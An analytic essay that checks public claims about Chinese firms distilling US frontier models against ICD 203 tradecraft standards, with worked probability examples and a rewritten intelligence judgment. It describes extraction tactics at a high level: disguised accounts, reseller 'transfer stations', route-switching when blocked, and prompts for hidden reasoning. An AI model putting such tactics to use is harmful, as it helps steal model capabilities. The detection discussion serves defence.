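A reader who knows ICD 203 might take "likely" to mean 55% to 80%, but could still understand the sentence in at least two ways. It could mean that each operation has a 55% to 80% chance of failing. The service would then have a 49% to 83% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Or it could mean there is a 55% to 80% chance that the system stops more than half of all operations. In that case, a system that stopped six operations in ten and one that stopped 99 in 100 would both meet the definition.

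The wording for level 5 is even weaker. A level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable states. A system could meet that definition and still fail to stop most of these operations, because a plausible claim can be wrong. The caution is reasonable, since the levels are based on expert judgment and not on trials against real state attackers.

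In the invented case, a contractor might tell the board that theft is unlikely because the isolated facility meets level 4. That conclusion does not follow from the level alone. The contractor also has to estimate how many operations the service would mount against the facility and how likely each would be to succeed. The contractor can use RAND's list of measures to identify what the facility lacks, but not to estimate how much risk remains once every measure is in place.

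### What the US agencies observed and what they inferred

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the most detailed public accusation about distillation so far. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a US company blocked them.

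The agencies seldom separate what somebody observed from what they concluded. A reader can do it for them.

| Claim | What somebody could observe | What the agencies had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product | The wording of the prompts | That MiniMax controlled the accounts |
| The companies switched routes when blocked | Similar requests stopping in one place and starting in another | That the same company sent both |
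| DeepSeek used US models to produce training data for its R1 model | The questions and answers | What DeepSeek did with the answers |
| Distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development | The number and sophistication of the requests | How much worse their models would be without it |
| The Chinese government was likely aware | The agencies do not say | Which officials knew, what they knew and when |

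The claims near the top follow closely from the evidence, but the claim about the "critical core" requires a much larger inference. The agencies base it on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company might run a large campaign even if distillation were only a useful supplement. Suppose the chance of seeing a campaign this big is 90% if distillation is the core and 60% if it is a supplement. Seeing the campaign would then multiply the odds that distillation is the core by only 1.5, raising a 50% estimate to 60%.

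A relatively small volume of data can also matter. A small set of good worked answers can improve a finished model far more than its size suggests, so billions of tokens could have a large effect even though developers train leading models on trillions. Seeing what happens when a company loses access would provide better evidence than volume.

Such evidence may be starting to appear. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Moonshot had begun distilling Google and Meta models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out. If Moonshot's next models fall behind, the agencies' judgment will look stronger, unless Google's and Meta's models are good substitutes. Constantin also notes that Z.AI's next flagship model is late. AI models run late for many reasons, so the delay may not mean that distillation was essential.

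The report about Moonshot also conflicts slightly with the September advisory, in which NSA, CISA and FBI listed several of Google's Gemini models among those Moonshot used. If the advisory was right, Moonshot cannot have first turned to Google in November, though it may have started to rely on Google more.

### Details a reader can check

The agencies name specific companies, models and dates, so some of their claims are easy to test. They write that DeepSeek used twelve US models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so it cannot have used either model to train the original R1. It might have used them to train later versions of V3, but then the period given in the advisory is wrong.

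The agencies may have merged evidence from several periods into one list. The mistake suggests that nobody compared the list with the models' release dates, which is a reason to be more careful with entries that outsiders can't check. The campaign could still have happened, and DeepSeek could have used the older models on the list at the stated time.

The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download. Moonshot would not have needed disguised accounts to train on that model's answers. The agencies list it with models whose weights OpenAI keeps private, so the length of the list overstates how many models Moonshot had to reach by deception.

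NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it excludes the cost of the distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek itself said the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. They cite outside analysts who put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. They also credit part of DeepSeek's success to better algorithms.

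The low figure therefore has at least three possible explanations, which could all be true: narrow accounting, better methods, and data taken from US models. An analyst following ICD 203 would say how much each one probably contributed, or admit that nobody outside DeepSeek knows. The advisory's passage on cost mentions only the third, distillation.

### What "likely" awareness leaves open

The agencies' only public judgment about the Chinese state is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If "likely" has its ICD 203 meaning, the probability is between 55% and 80%. The agencies give no confidence level or evidence for the claim, so a reader can't tell whether it is based on an intercepted message or on the general belief that Chinese officials watch leading AI companies closely.

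The judgment also differs between the summary and the section on attribution. The summary says the government was likely aware that six named companies had extracted data. The attribution section says it likely knew that China's AI sector had turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy". An official could easily know about one company's activity without knowing of a strategy for the whole sector.

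The judgment also needs a date for "awareness". In April 2026 the Chinese embassy dismissed a White House accusation about distillation as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, so at least some Chinese officials knew by then what the US government was alleging. If awareness in September counts, the judgment is close to certain and the reader learns almost nothing from it. A judgment that officials knew from the companies themselves in 2024 would be far more interesting and much harder to establish.

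The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* correctly distinguishes awareness from direction. A 70% chance that officials knew about the campaigns could include a 60% chance that they directed them, or only a 5% chance. The two would justify very different policies, because a government can call off campaigns it ordered but may have little control over those it merely knows about.

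According to The Next Web, an embassy spokesman called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A fair assessment should record the denial, but it has almost no diagnostic value, because the embassy would probably have denied the accusation whether or not it was true. The companies' silence is equally weak evidence, since lawyers often advise innocent and guilty clients alike to say nothing.

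### Acting on a suspicion

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory is strongest on what labs should do, as an advisory should be. The agencies recommend, for instance, watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum limits, and comparing records with cloud providers, because a company that spreads its requests across several services may look harmless to each of them.

They also suggest that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake will get worse answers without knowing it. How often that happens depends on the base rate. Suppose 1,000 of a lab's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the rest will flag 900 distiller accounts and 9,990 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will belong to distillers.

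If the lab requires stronger evidence, so that it flags only one ordinary customer in 10,000, it will wrongly flag about 100 customers. Distillers will then make up 90% of the flagged accounts, if the stricter test still catches as many distillers. A lab should therefore measure its false alarms on accounts it knows to be innocent before it changes the answers any customer gets.

### How six companies became "China"

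The claim about the state grew stronger as others repeated it. The next table compares the wording in two government documents with that in press coverage.

| Text | Who did it | The state's role |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April 2026 | "Foreign entities, principally based in China" | Not stated in this phrase |
| News report on the memo | "China-backed actors" | Support |
| Advisory, September 2026 | Six named companies | Likely awareness |
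| News headline on the advisory | "China" | The state appears to be the thief |

The memo came from Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. The phrase "China-backed" comes from Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which also uses the more accurate "China-based" a few lines later. "Backed" means that the state helps, whereas "based" gives only a location. The headline is from Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), whose text names the six companies and includes the qualified judgment about the government. A board member who reads only the headline therefore gets a different claim.

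Other coverage changed the advisory's legal meaning. The advisory's summary describes breaches of US companies' terms of use, but CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the government as accusing companies of distilling models "illegally". A breach of contract may also break a law, but that is for a court to decide, and the author should not treat it as established.

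Multiple reports based on the same source add no independent evidence. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) both summarise the same advisory. The WaterISAC notice, written for water utilities, is useful because it gives the advisory's official number, AA26-251A, and carefully says that the agencies "allege" the activity. Three news articles also cover the advisory, so all five reports count as one source.

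The memo gives readers little to examine. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, it states that the US government "has information indicating" that the campaigns are taking place. That phrase could cover anything from a lab's complaint to a recorded phone call. It doesn't satisfy the rules on describing sources and uncertainty, though a policy memo doesn't have to.

### How a lab attributes a campaign

An AI company has better evidence than a newspaper because it can read the requests sent to its models. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed distillation campaigns against its Claude models. The following details come from The Slop, a minor news site, and an author should confirm them in Anthropic's own statement before using them. Anthropic reportedly linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three companies and counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and more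 than 150,000 by DeepSeek. DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounted for only about 1% of the total.

Anthropic reportedly attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, data about the requests and signs of shared infrastructure. This account of the evidence is more useful than the White House's. But "high confidence" does not give the probability that Anthropic named the right company, which is the same defect as in the 2007 estimate on Iran. The lab also had a commercial interest in the answer, so readers need to know what other explanations it considered.

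There are two other possible explanations. A transfer station may serve many customers, including ordinary people in countries Anthropic does not serve, so requests from one address may not all come from one company. A company's developers may also use Claude for their daily work. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and revise its own software, which could produce many exchanges without any training on the answers.

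The content of requests can distinguish these explanations better than the number of requests can. According to The Next Web, the agencies describe prompts that ask a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. A developer fixing a bug seldom needs that reasoning, but a company training a rival model would find it very valuable. Suppose an analyst initially thinks a group of accounts is equally likely to belong to distillers or ordinary developers.

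| Observation | Chance if distilling | Chance if ordinary work | Probability of distilling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy use | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Repeated requests for hidden reasoning as well | 40% | 1% | 98% |

These figures are invented and assume that the two observations are independent, given the explanation. Heavy use barely changes the estimate. The requests for reasoning leave little doubt about the purpose, but they do not show which company sent them.

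In one case Anthropic apparently kept observation and inference apart. It said it saw DeepSeek's accounts asking for "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries", and that the purpose was probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics. A reader who doubts the purpose can still accept the observation. If more published claims were written this way, outsiders could argue about them productively.

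The February disclosure and the September advisory may share evidence, since the agencies could have used Anthropic's records. The agencies must have had other sources for some claims, because the advisory also describes the distillation of OpenAI, Google and xAI models. An author should treat the two documents' evidence about Claude as partly overlapping and ask Anthropic or the agencies which findings are independent.

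### From past activity to future danger

Some writers also predict the effects of distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that more capable Chinese AI "will" affect intrusions by hacking groups such as Volt Typhoon, and gives no probability in that passage. It also reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan worked on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that China's armed forces use Chinese AI, but it does not show that the system depended on abilities taken from American models, because a less capable DeepSeek model might have worked just as well.

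Just Security published an argument that the US government has its own interest in stopping distillation, since Chinese companies may pass the abilities they gain to China's army and intelligence services. That may be a good case for a policy, but ICD 203 would require an analyst to leave out the recommendation and estimate how often such transfers happen. An author at a lab can cite the article for its reasoning but would need another source for that estimate.

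The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 forecasts that AI could transform cyber operations within months. That gives a rough timeframe, but "could" doesn't indicate how likely this is, and two readers might disagree about whether a rise in attacks amounted to a transformation.

None of these documents gives a probability that an intelligence service will copy a particular lab's weights in a particular year. The advisory concerns companies that query a publicly available service, so it does not show that the intelligence service in the invented case has switched from stealing weights to distillation. It therefore should not trigger the indicator that would lower the lab's estimate from 10% to 4%.

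If US labs succeed in blocking the distillation described in the advisory, a foreign government that wants the same abilities may have more reason to steal the weights. This is speculation, but an author can treat it as an assumption to monitor by checking whether attempted break-ins rise after the lab closes large numbers of suspicious accounts.

### The documents compared

The next table checks the three most detailed documents against the tradecraft standards that matter most to a lab. It covers only the claims discussed here and is not a grade for each document as a whole.

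| Standard | RAND, 2024 | Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | NSA, CISA and FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources | Gives the experts' backgrounds and public examples for most methods | Gives the experts' fields and how the researchers consulted them | Cite DeepSeek's own paper for its training cost, but no evidence beside the claim of government awareness |
| State likelihood | Scores one step of one operation | Converts yes-or-no answers to scores and leaves "likely thwart" undefined | Use "likely" for government awareness and state most other claims as fact |
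| Explain uncertainty | Describes which methods and attackers divided the experts | Describes the main disputes but does not publish the full scores | Give no confidence level beside the claim of government awareness |
| Separate evidence from judgment | Mostly does so | Mostly does so | Often combine requests with the purpose behind them |
| Consider alternatives | Gives reasons why its scores may be too low, but few why they may be too high | Presents both sides of the dispute over physical security | Do not weigh other explanations for DeepSeek's low costs |
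| Help the reader decide | Lists defences for each class of attacker | Lists defences and what they cost in daily work | Tell labs what to look for and how to respond |
| Allow a later check | Few events could prove a score wrong | Readers can't check unpublished scores | Name companies, models and periods, which exposed an error |

The agencies do worst at explaining their evidence and best at making claims that someone can check. An author who draws on the advisory can rely more on its description of methods, which other labs can compare with their own records, than on its judgment about the Chinese government.

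### One judgment rewritten

That judgment, "Likely with Chinese government awareness", is short enough to rewrite in full. The version below follows ICD 203, but its evidence, probabilities and confidence level are invented because the agencies have not published theirs.

> It is likely (about 70%) that by the end of 2025 at least one Chinese official responsible for AI policy knew that one or more of the six companies was using disguised accounts to distil US models. It is very unlikely (about 15%) that officials directed or paid for any of these campaigns. The 70% includes that possibility. We have low confidence in both judgments. Our main source is one former employee of one company, who heard about a briefing for officials but did not attend it. We have no direct evidence about the other five companies. We assume that large AI companies tell officials how they train their models. If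 that is wrong, our first estimate falls to about 40%. The companies may instead have acted for commercial reasons without telling the government, which would explain the activity in their accounts equally well. A government contract or order that mentions distillation would raise our estimate that officials directed a campaign.

Readers of this version can see who had to be aware, of what and by when. They can also see that awareness is much more likely than direction, and that both estimates depend heavily on one person's second-hand account. Real agencies might have to leave out the employee to protect a source, but they could still publish the date, the two probabilities and the commercial explanation.
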